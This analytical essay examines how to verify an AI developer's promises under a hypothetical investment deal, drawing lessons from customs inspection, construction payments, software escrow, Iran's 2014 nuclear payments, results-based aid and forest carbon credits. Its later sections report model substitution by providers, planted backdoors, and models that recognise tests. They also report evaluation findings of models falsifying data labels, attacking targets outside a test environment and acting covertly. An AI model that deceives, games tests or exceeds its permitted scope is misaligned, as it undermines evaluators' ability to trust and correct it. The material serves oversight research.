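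| Method | Importer owing $200,000 | Importer owing $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting shipments, before | Smuggles 50%, gains $50,000 | Smuggles 25%, gains $12,500 |
| Splitting shipments, after | Smuggles 25%, gains $25,000 | Smuggles 12.5%, gains $6,250 |
| Using a zone | Smuggles 80%, gains $40,000 | Smuggles 40%, loses $20,000 |

After the crackdown, the small importer keeps splitting shipments but smuggles half as much, while the large one moves to the zone and smuggles more. The same could happen with a compute limit. Strict checks on declared chips may keep small developers honest, while the developer with the most to gain sets up a separate facility that the verifier never visits.

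Coverage probably explains much of the difference between the Philippine results and the wider ones. Yang notes that less than half of Philippine imports were subject to inspection in those years, whereas programmes that reported a figure usually covered 80 to 90 per cent. The Philippines extended inspection to essentially all imports in March 1992. *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, by Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, argues that in theory inspection could increase or reduce fraud, and its estimates suggest that inspection reduced fraud in the Philippines. This need not contradict Yang, who measured the effect of lowering one threshold in a partial programme.

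Governments have since given up much of this work. The Trade Facilitation Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) entered into force on 22 February 2017, according to *The Legal Status of Pre-shipment Inspection Before and After*. It bars members from requiring pre-shipment inspection for tariff classification or customs valuation and discourages new requirements for other types of pre-shipment inspection, according to the text in the WTO's *Measure 10.5*. The International Trade Centre's *Getting Down to Business* explains that mandatory inspections can be an unnecessary and costly barrier to trade. Inspection can therefore lose support because it delays exporters, even when it covers its cost to the government.

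Exporters also need a way to raise complaints about inspectors. The WTO set up an Independent Entity to help resolve disputes between exporters and inspection companies. In June 2026 several WTO members asked for follow-up work on modernising it, as World Trade Scanner reported in *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues*.

### Staged payment in construction

A building takes months or years to deliver and the client can't return it, so construction contracts usually provide for staged payments. The contractor applies for payment every month or at agreed milestones, and a certifier, often the architect or engineer, values the finished work and certifies the sum due. The client appoints and pays the certifier, who therefore hardly counts as a third party under the ISO/IEC definition but must still act fairly towards both sides.

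Liability affects how certifiers use their discretion. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), the House of Lords held that a client could sue an architect who had negligently certified too large a payment. English courts have been less willing to let contractors sue certifiers for certifying too little. A certifier worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to err towards certifying too little. An AI verifier that owed a duty only to the investor would have the same reason to err towards reporting that the developer had failed.

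The client also keeps back a percentage of each payment, called retention, which in Britain is often 3 to 5 per cent. On a 10 million pound contract with 5 per cent retention, the client holds 500,000 pounds when the building is essentially complete. It normally releases half then and the rest after a period in which the contractor must return to fix defects. At the error rates used earlier for the AI deal (p = 0.6, q = 0.1), the last 250,000 pounds would deter shortcuts worth up to 125,000 pounds. That is enough to make a contractor return to repair a leaking roof, but not to deter one who could save a million pounds on the foundations.

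Clients usually keep retention money with their own funds rather than in true escrow, so a contractor may lose it if the client goes bankrupt. An AI developer runs a similar risk when the investor holds the escrow money itself.

Contractors need cash to pay workers and suppliers, so they can't wait years for a court to settle a dispute over a certificate. Under Britain's Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either side of most construction contracts can refer a dispute at any time to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The losing side must comply at once, though it can reopen the matter later in court or arbitration.

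This speed makes decisions somewhat less accurate, and courts will generally enforce an adjudicator's decision even if it contains a mistake. The parties can tolerate that because a later judgment can order the money back, provided the recipient is still solvent. A provisional decision would suit a disputed tranche of an AI investment for the same reason. It would be less suitable for hosted access and unsuitable for published weights, which cannot be recalled.

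### Source code escrow

Companies that license software usually receive a compiled program, which their engineers can't easily change. Maintaining it requires the source code, the human-readable version that the supplier often keeps as a trade secret. If the supplier goes bankrupt, a customer without the code may have a critical system that nobody can repair.

In source code escrow, the supplier deposits the code with an escrow agent. A useful deposit also includes documentation, the tools needed to build the program and any special hardware. The contract requires the supplier to update the deposit at set intervals. The agent typically releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt, the software project ends or the supplier refuses to carry out agreed maintenance. The parties word these conditions as plainly as they can because the customer needs the code quickly. After release, the customer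 typically gets only limited rights, such as permission to fix errors.

Many software escrow agreements have a procedure for disputed releases. The customer notifies the agent that a trigger has occurred, the agent informs the supplier, and the supplier has a fixed period to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. The supplier's bankruptcy is easy to prove, but it can also defeat the arrangement, because the law may give creditors a claim on the supplier's assets, including the code in escrow.

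The escrow agent can just store the deposit, or the customer can pay to have it tested. Companies use different names for the levels of testing, but the levels generally range from listing the files to fully rebuilding the software.

| Level | What the tester does | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File list | Confirms that the files are readable and lists them | Essential files may be missing |
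| Completeness review | Compares the files with the build instructions and looks for missing tools | The instructions may not work |
| Build | Compiles the program on a clean machine | The result may differ from the version the customer uses |
| Full rebuild and comparison | Tests the rebuilt program against the customer's version | Later updates may never reach the agent |

No independent survey appears to have measured how often untested deposits across the industry would prove unusable. Escrow companies advertise high rates of incomplete deposits, but they sell the tests, and their figures cover only deposits that someone chose to have tested, which may not be typical. There is still a clear reason to expect problems, because the supplier gains little from preparing a good deposit and the customer usually discovers a bad one only after the supplier has stopped responding.

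### What commercial "AI escrow" covers

Escrow companies now sell a version of this service for AI products, but its purpose is to keep the customer operating if the supplier fails. The deposit may include a model's weights, the code that runs it, configuration files, and the training data or a description of it. A bank that relies on a small supplier's model to read loan applications might use it, for example.

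The release also goes in the opposite direction from the hypothetical deal: the developer deposits its own product, and the customer receives it if the developer fails. A tester can confirm that the deposited model loads and gives the same answers as the live service without learning whether the developer exceeded a compute limit or ignored its safety framework.

Even the continuity protection has gaps. Many AI products send their users' requests to a model that another company hosts, so the supplier has no weights to deposit. The highest level of software testing is also difficult to reproduce for AI models. Compiling a program from its source code may take minutes, while training a large model again could cost as much as it did the first time and would be unlikely to produce identical weights. A tester will therefore usually only check that the deposited weights run. Each deposit of a powerful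 model's weights also creates another copy that a thief could target.

A deposit could still help a verifier by preserving the model as it was on a particular date. The verifier can test that version and the developer cannot quietly alter it, though customers may be using a different one.

### Applying these models to the four conditions

The arrangements in all three fields need a specification that the parties agree on before anyone performs, an inspector who can examine the goods, building or software directly, and a quick way to settle disputes. The hypothetical deal's weight-security condition comes closest to meeting those needs. The parties can agree on the locks and access controls in advance, an inspector can visit and certify them much as an architect certifies a wall, and the investor can hold back part of the money until a second visit.

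The evaluation condition resembles a software deposit, provided the contract names the tests and the exact model. The compute limit is more like Philippine customs, where some routes were not inspected. The safety framework will lead to disputes about quality, which banks refuse to judge, so the parties would need an adjudicator who understands AI development. They should appoint the adjudicator and agree on access to confidential records at the outset. Otherwise, the developer could use up the 28 days negotiating over who may read its logs.

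## Payments tied to verified conduct in arms control, aid and carbon markets

Most of what the AI developer promises in the hypothetical deal is conduct, such as staying under a compute limit for a year, rather than something an inspector can examine, such as a cargo, a building or source code. Governments have paid for conduct under nuclear agreements, aid agencies have paid for it in public services, and companies have paid for it in forest protection. These are all working practices, but none is full escrow, because the payer or an allied body usually decides whether to release the money.

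### Iran's restricted funds, 2014

By 2013 sanctions had blocked Iran's access to about 100 billion dollars of its foreign exchange, much of it oil revenue in foreign banks. On 24 November that year Iran signed an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would freeze parts of its nuclear programme for six months, and the six governments would relax some sanctions and give it access to 4.2 billion dollars of its own money.

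The most urgent item was Iran's uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, which takes fairly little further work to bring to weapons grade. Iran agreed to dilute half of the stockpile it held as gas and convert the other half to an oxide that is hard to enrich further. *White House* (2014), a page from the US Institute of Peace, reproduces the US government's published payment schedule. The last column below was calculated by subtraction.

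| Date in 2014 | Payment (million dollars) | Specific step the inspectors had to confirm | Still withheld (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 550 | None | 3,650 |
| 1 March | 450 | Half of the required dilution complete | 3,200 |
| 7 March | 550 | None | 2,650 |
| 10 April | 550 | None | 2,100 |
| 15 April | 450 | All of the required dilution complete | 1,650 |
| 14 May | 550 | None | 1,100 |
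| 17 June | 550 | None | 550 |
| 20 July | 550 | All commitments fulfilled | 0 |

Every payment, even those not tied to a specific step, also depended on confirmation from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran had to act first, so it stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent by 20 January but received no money until February.

The agency alone was responsible for verifying the nuclear measures, but the United States controlled the money, acting as its own escrow agent. In a press call transcribed in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan* (2014), US officials said that they would assess compliance together with the other governments and the agency, and that Iran would lose its remaining payments if they found a breach. A Joint Commission of experts from all the parties, including Iran, met at least monthly to discuss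 problems and referred any decisions to senior diplomats. According to Wilner's *US releases $450 million of frozen Iranian funds*, when the fifth payment fell due, the US Treasury took the steps to release it after the agency's report.

The officials also said on the call that they had held back enough for the last three payments to keep "significant leverage". By the end only 550 million dollars remained, which alone would have been a weak deterrent to a state that wanted a bomb. Most of the pressure came from the risk of losing the chance of a wider agreement that would free far more of Iran's money, and from the US government's threat of new sanctions if Iran cheated. An investor whose last tranche is small can likewise keep some influence if the developer expects to need a larger investment later.

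The Arms Control Association, a US organisation that tracked the agreement, lists every Iranian step and every payment as completed. The parties extended the arrangement several times. Iran received a further $2.8 billion by November 2014 for more work on its uranium, including turning 25 kilograms of the oxide into reactor fuel, and then $700 million a month. The procedure could therefore work, but we can't tell from this record how much of Iran's compliance was due to the payments.

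The association notes reports that the early payments were difficult to transfer to Iranian banks, although an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied any problem. Foreign banks that feared sanctions had little reason to process the transfers quickly. A developer would therefore want its contract to define release as the money arriving in its account, since an instruction to pay may not result in a completed transfer.

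### What the inspectors could confirm

Much of the agreement's success came from work done before the first payment. The governments and Iran negotiated technical understandings with the IAEA present, and US officials described the agency as the "consumer" of the result. The understandings specified what inspectors should find at each site, when they would receive information and which research Iran could continue. Inspectors, who had previously visited the enrichment plant at Fordow weekly and the one at Natanz every two weeks, now had daily access to both.

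Uranium dilution is relatively easy to verify, because inspectors can weigh declared material and measure its enrichment, but the figures still needed a clear definition. Wilner reported in April that Iran had diluted 75 per cent of its stockpile, while the Arms Control Association records half. Both could be describing the same facts. If Iran had diluted half of the stockpile and converted another quarter, 75 per cent was no longer in its original form, but only 50 per cent had been diluted.

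Iran also promised to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, only to replace broken ones. The agency gained access to the workshops and to information about failures, and its inspectors checked whether Iran built more centrifuges than had broken.

Confirming that something never happened is much harder. Iran also promised to build no new enrichment sites, and the association marks this promise as kept, but the only evidence it cites is a letter in which Iran told the agency that it would build none. Inspectors can watch known plants every day without learning about an undeclared one. A compute limit has the same weakness. Proposals for verifying international AI agreements borrow many ideas from nuclear inspection and face this problem too.

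### A clean report and a cancelled deal

The full agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, continued to tie sanctions relief to inspection. Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* (2015) explains that the main relief would begin when the IAEA verified Iran's first set of commitments. That happened on 16 January 2016. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), the United States lifted its nuclear-related sanctions after the Secretary of State confirmed that the IAEA had verified the required measures.

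Later relief depended less on inspection. The next stage was due eight years after the agreement took effect, or sooner if the agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The stage could therefore begin without that conclusion.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear agreement and reimpose its sanctions. UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018) reported that he objected to limits on enrichment expiring within 10 to 15 years, and did not claim that Iran had broken the terms. The next day the head of the IAEA confirmed that Iran was carrying out its commitments (Amano, 2018, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*). The largest source of sanctions relief thus withdrew because it disliked the terms, even though the verifier had found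 Iran compliant.

The earlier formula accounts for this risk through s, the chance that the resource holder pays after a pass. Suppose the investor in the hypothetical deal always withholds the 100 million dollars after a failure but has only a 50% chance of paying after a pass. At the usual error rates, the money then deters violations worth up to 25 million dollars instead of 50 million. A neutral escrow agent could have reduced this risk for instalments it already held, but it could not have stopped the United States from reimposing sanctions, just as no escrow agent can make an investor sign the next contract.

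Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019. It shut inspectors out after US and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war followed in February 2026. Iran and the United States tried again in June 2026 with a 60-day memorandum that envisaged access to frozen funds. Iran announced that the United States had agreed to release $12 billion, but Washington did not confirm it (The National, *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion*, 2026). The same week, Iran was still refusing to let UN inspectors into the bombed sites (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The memorandum expired in August without a breakthrough (Arab News, *Can the US force Iran into a deal through economic pressure alone?*).

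The gap in inspections has also made any future deal harder to verify. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a November 2026 IAEA report in which the agency could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors account for material between visits. If inspectors return, they will have to reconstruct more than a year of possible movements. An AI developer that stops keeping compute logs during a dispute with its investor would leave its verifier with a similar gap.

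### Results-based aid

Aid agencies traditionally reimburse a government's spending on items such as teachers' salaries or building materials. Under results-based aid, they pay when the government achieves a result. The World Bank has run a large version called Program-for-Results since 2012. Each loan contains disbursement-linked indicators, which are results with a price attached, and the release works roughly as follows:

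1. The Bank and the government agree on an indicator, such as the number of rural households with a working water connection, and on the payment for achieving it.
2. They write a verification protocol, which defines the indicator, names the source of the data and sets out how someone will check it.
3. The government runs the programme and reports its results.
4. An independent verification agent checks the report. This may be a national audit office, a university, a private firm or a public body that does not run the programme.
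5. The Bank reviews the agent's findings and decides how much to pay.

Much of the outcome depends on how terms are defined. If a house counts as "connected" once a pipe reaches it, a government can earn the money without supplying water. A protocol can prevent this by requiring that water flow on the day of an unannounced visit.

Verification agents usually check a sample. Suppose a ministry claims payment for 100,000 connections at 200 dollars each, and the agent visits 500 chosen at random and finds 450 working. The best estimate is that 90 percent of the connections work, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. The Bank could then pay for 90,000 connections, which comes to 18 million dollars instead of 20 million.

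Under payment for the verified share, a ministry gains nothing by exaggerating, but it loses nothing either. A ministry with 90,000 working connections expects 18 million dollars whether it reports 90,000 or 100,000. A penalty for overstatement would give it a reason to report accurately. A simple pass mark is worse. If the protocol pays in full whenever at least 80 per cent of the sample is verified, a ministry with 85,000 working connections can report 100,000 and will almost certainly be paid for all of them.

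### Paying for vaccinated children

Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines in poorer countries, began a similar scheme in 2000. It paid governments $20 for each additional child, compared with a baseline year, who received a third dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The data came mainly from the governments' own health systems.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation* (Lim et al., 2008) compared these reports with household surveys, in which interviewers look at vaccination cards or ask mothers which vaccines their children received. Official reports implied that countries in the scheme had vaccinated 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested about 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, when the survey estimate would have justified about $150 million.

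A gap between official and surveyed coverage does not by itself prove that anyone lied, because both figures can be wrong for innocent reasons. Surveys can be wrong because families lose vaccination cards or mothers misremember, and researchers have to fill in the years between surveys with a statistical model. Health ministries calculate official coverage by dividing the doses given by the estimated number of children, so an outdated census can produce coverage above 100 per cent.

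In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) tested whether the payments widened the gap. They examined African countries before and after the payments began, using measles vaccination, which the scheme did not reward, as a comparison. Exaggeration grew for the rewarded vaccine. An old census can't easily explain this, because it would inflate the figures for both vaccines.

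They found a second pattern in primary schools. After governments replaced school fees with per-pupil grants, official enrolment figures rose relative to survey estimates. The grants gave schools a reason to mislead their own government, whereas the vaccine scheme gave governments a reason to mislead a foreign donor. A chief executive's letter about compute use could likewise be sincere but false if the teams that supplied the figures stood to gain from a lower number.

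Gavi had independent auditors visit a sample of clinics, recount the vaccinations in their records and compare the total with what the government had reported. A country had to reach 80 per cent agreement to qualify for reward payments. This check could catch a ministry that inflated its clinics' totals, but not a nurse who recorded doses that no child received. The household surveys caught more because their evidence came from outside the reporting system that payments were based on. A verifier that compares a developer's compute declaration with the developer's own logs is doing the equivalent of the clinic recount. Electricity bills or a chip supplier's delivery records would be closer to the household surveys, provided that the developer can't influence them.

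### Forest carbon credits

A company that wants to compensate for its emissions can buy carbon credits, each of which represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that someone else removed or avoided emitting. Many credits come from projects that protect threatened forests. Verra, a US non-profit, is the world's largest certifier. It approves the rules and issues the credits, while independent auditors check each project.

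The project developer first forecasts how much forest would disappear without the project. This forecast is the baseline. Under the older rules, the developer usually built it from past deforestation in a reference region, and the auditor confirmed that it had used an approved method. Later the auditor checks how much forest actually disappeared, mainly with satellite images and field measurements. The number of credits is then, before various deductions,

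(B − A) × c,

where B is the forecast loss in hectares, A is the actual loss and c is the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that each hectare would release.

Suppose a project developer forecasts a loss of 2,000 hectares, the forest loses 500, and each hectare holds 400 tonnes. The project earns 600,000 credits. If similar forest without a project lost the equivalent of 600 hectares, the project saved only 100 hectares and should have earned 40,000 credits. This could happen even if the auditor measured the surviving forest perfectly. A 10 per cent error in the actual loss would change the total by only 20,000 credits, while the error in the forecast baseline adds 560,000.

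An honest auditor can approve this because, in ISO/IEC's terms, the auditor verifies the actual loss but can only validate the baseline as plausible. The credit is the baseline minus the actual loss, so although it looks like a measurement, it is no more reliable than the baseline forecast.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, West and colleagues (2023) examined 26 project sites in six countries. For each site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted blend of unprotected areas whose deforestation had followed a similar path before the project began. They used later deforestation in the blend to estimate what would have happened at the site without the project. They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation and that the others had reduced it by much less than claimed. For the 18 projects with enough public data, only about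 5.4 million of an expected 89 million credits, or 6 per cent, corresponded to additional reductions.

Defenders of the projects objected to the comparison areas. In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard and colleagues (2023) argued that the study used unsuitable forest data, matched projects to poor controls and made calculation errors that biased it against finding an effect. According to the campaign group Third World Network, Verra also disputed the method of an earlier version but accepted that its own system could be improved. In *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) applied a different matching method to 40 projects and estimated that deforestation was 47 per cent lower than in comparable forest during the first five years. That result is much more favourable, but it does not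 show whether the projects slowed deforestation by as much as their credits claimed.

Researchers can narrow this disagreement with better maps and more closely matched controls, but they can't settle it by inspecting the forest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. In the example above, a control that lost 1,200 hectares instead of 600 would justify 280,000 credits, seven times as many.

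In November 2023 Verra published a new method under which it manages baseline setting itself. Project developers can no longer pick the reference region that suits them, which removes a source of bias. Verra still earns fees on the credits it issues, and its baseline is still a forecast. Project developers also normally pay their auditors, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat found that such payment can distort reports. But even an auditor with no financial interest could not have observed the baseline.

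### Counts, actions and counterfactuals

A verifier can check a count of something that exists or has occurred, such as kilograms of uranium or vaccinated children, against a second source. It can check whether a party took an action against records and witnesses. It is harder to establish that a party refrained from an action, because evidence of the action could be anywhere. A verifier can only assess an estimate of a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under different circumstances.

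The same promise can involve any of these, depending on how the parties word it. The table shows how the distinction applies to the four conditions in the hypothetical deal.

| Condition | Count | Action | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Compute used on declared chips | The developer trained nothing on undeclared chips | It trained less than it would have without the deal |
| Evaluation threshold | The score of a named model file | The developer gave customers that same model | The model is less dangerous than it would have been |
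| Weight security | The number of staff who can copy the weights | The developer installed the specified controls | A thief would have succeeded without them |
| Safety framework | The number of required tests completed | The developer delayed release until mitigations were in place | It would otherwise have released the model sooner |

Investors should be wary of paying for anything in the last column. Suppose an investor offers 20 million dollars if the developer postpones a new model by three months. The verifier can easily confirm that the model came out on 1 October, but not that the developer would otherwise have released it on 1 July, because that date comes from the developer's own plans. A developer that already expected to miss July could collect the money without changing anything. Payment for cancelling a training run has the same problem, since the developer can announce an enormous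 run that it never intended to start.

A fixed limit, such as "no training run above an agreed amount of compute", avoids this problem because the verifier can check it without estimating what the developer would have done otherwise. The investor needs that estimate only to decide whether the condition is worth paying for. If the limit is just a condition on an investment it already wants to make, the investor may not mind that a cautious developer would have complied anyway.

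A public funder trying to reduce risk would care a great deal whether its payments changed what developers did. Suppose it pays ten developers 10 million dollars each to stay under a compute limit, and eight of them had no plans to exceed it. The verifier can correctly certify all ten, but the funder has spent 100 million dollars to change the conduct of two developers, and the certificates don't show which two. A lower limit would constrain more of them, but the developers planning to use the most compute would then be the most likely to turn the money down.

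## Why AI systems are harder to inspect than physical goods

The evaluation threshold looks like the easiest of the hypothetical deal's four conditions to check, because the score of a named model file on a named test is a count that the verifier can repeat. But the score helps the investor only if the inspection satisfies five assumptions:

1. The item the verifier inspects is the item people use.
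2. The sample the verifier tests represents the whole.
3. The inspection does not change the behaviour it measures.
4. The verifier can detect copies and later changes.
5. The verifier can look closely enough without taking the owner's secrets.

A crate of computer chips satisfies these five assumptions fairly well. An inspector can open it, test some chips at random and seal it again. A chip works the same way on a test bench as in a data centre, and nobody can copy it without a factory. An AI model breaks some of the assumptions more badly than others, although people usually argue that AI is harder to inspect because a model breaks all five.

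### Whether the approved model is the one in use

A verifier that has a model file can identify it exactly by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. If anyone alters even one of the model's billions of weights, the hash changes. Inspectors of physical goods have no test of identity this precise. But customers with hosted access never see the file, so they can't compute its hash, and the company could be answering them with a different model.

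*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises. The provider might run a compressed copy of the advertised model to save computing power, or send a random share of requests to a cheaper one. It might also pick out questions that look like benchmark tests and answer only those with the real model.

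Partial substitution, in which a provider answers some requests with a different model, is hard to detect from outside. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for it, no single response reveals it, and honest providers also run the same model with different settings and default instructions. A tester therefore has to distinguish a substitute from every legitimate way of serving the real model. Audits can be cheap, and one of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in access charges. But if a provider diverts 1 per cent of requests, an audit of that size will include two diverted requests on average, and 13 per cent of such audits will include none.

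Outside auditors struggle to detect when a developer has substituted another model for the approved one, mainly because they lack access. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only the interface that customers see and have no control over the provider's internal logging. A verifier with a contractual right to enter the developer's systems could compare the fingerprint of the file on the serving machines with the approved one, on dates that the developer can't predict.

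The tested model can also differ from the released one without any intent to deceive, because developers often want test results before launch, when the model is still changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, states that the evaluation group Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version". An escrow agent instructed to pay only after the final file has been tested could not release funds based on that result.

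### Changes after approval

Developers keep adjusting models after launch, often by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training. Fine-tuning changes the model's hash, or fingerprint. A verifier can easily tell from the new hash that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters, because fixing a spelling habit and removing a safeguard both produce a new hash. The contract therefore has to specify which changes require a new test.

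A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Most products give the model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and connect it to tools such as a web browser. OpenAI measured the effect of instructions in simulated office work, where a model might make an unauthorised purchase or disclose private data. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol produced such outcomes in 18.8 per cent of runs, but in only 8.0 per cent when the instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval. The same policy made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, with rates of 3.4 and 3.0 per cent.

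Tools and settings can change just as quickly. Less than four weeks after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that answers one question at a time poses different risks from the same model running continuously with access to someone's email. A certificate should therefore cover the prompts, tools and monitoring software as well as the weights. The verifier can fingerprint these additional components too, because they are all text or code.

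Undeclared copies are much harder to deal with. A fingerprint can show that two files match, but it doesn't help the verifier find a hidden copy. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and a thief can give the copy a completely different fingerprint by altering one weight. A promise that no other copy exists has the same weakness as Iran's promise to build no new enrichment sites.

### What a clean sample proves

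If 1 per cent of the chips in a large batch are faulty, an inspector who tests 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty chip. The chance that all 300 work is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that fails none of n independent tests. The highest failure rate r that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

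(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives r ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 is still plausible. If people use the model 10 million times, that could mean 3,000 failures. To bring the plausible number down to a single failure in 10 million uses, the verifier would need about 30 million clean tests. Three thousand rude answers may be tolerable, but 3,000 sets of usable weapon instructions would not be.

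The tests must also be independent. If the verifier writes 100 scenarios and rephrases each one 100 times, it may learn little more from the 10,000 tests than it would from 100. In the worst case, a failure rate of 3 per cent is still plausible even if the system passes every test.

Sampling is harder for a model mainly because a verifier can't take a random sample of the requests that customers will send next year, whereas an inspector can sample the actual crate. The figure of 3 in 10,000 holds only if real use resembles the tests, and small differences between them can have large effects. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions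 ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, a rate about 30 times lower.

Apollo's tests of the same model show how a small sample can miss a rare fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so the smaller sample was enough to reveal the fault. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

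### Faults that someone has planted

More testing will eventually find most accidental faults, but not necessarily one that somebody has hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, so a customer who knows the secret can always get approval by changing the last few digits of the requested amount. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because the program handles ordinary applications normally.

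"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a hidden check to the program, which behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible number of test inputs will expose the backdoor.

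This proof covers a tester who can only send inputs and read the results, not one who can examine the weights. For two simple types of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an inspector with the complete weights and training data can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. In those cases the trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

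Neither proof shows that a developer could hide a backdoor in the large, many-layered models behind chatbots from an inspector who has the weights, or that any developer has planted one. Both proofs also rely on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

A client may be able to disable a backdoor that it can't find. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the secret signal that triggers the backdoor, if the client knows roughly how large the signal is. Training the model a little further is less dependable, because a backdoor based on digital signatures can survive it. A verifier could also supply the random numbers used in training and check a proof that the developer trained the model correctly, though Goldwasser and colleagues expect the proof to take considerably more work than the training. A verifier that has only run tests should therefore not certify that a model contains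 no backdoor.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that its engineers had deliberately programmed to recognise the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. The podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use even if nobody intends it to, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

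*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. Because the researchers asked outright, they treat the results as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. The real sessions came from public collections, which may not match any developer's traffic.

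Models' ability to recognize tests can also be detected in their internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had risen within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models.

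Developers and evaluators also record how often models mention being tested during actual tests, usually by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The table combines Apollo's figures with two other sets. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real coding work. The figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, comes from cheema's essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

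| Model and setting | What counts as awareness | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Written reasoning mentions a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tests and effort | Written reasoning mentions a test | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Written reasoning mentions a test | 50.6% |
| Six OpenAI models, warnings test | Written reasoning mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
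| The same six models, real use | Written reasoning mentions a test | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal readings link awareness to a choice the model made | 43% |

Counts based on written reasoning miss some cases in which models think they are being tested, since Anthropic states in its report on the earlier Mythos 5 that models don't always put this awareness into words. Figures from real use also show that models sometimes mistake genuine work for a test, which could make them careless with it.

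### How recognition changes the result

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for inspectors if it changes how the model behaves. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence that it does. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But models acted covertly less often when their reasoning recognised a test than when it did not, so part of the drop may have come from the model recognising tests.

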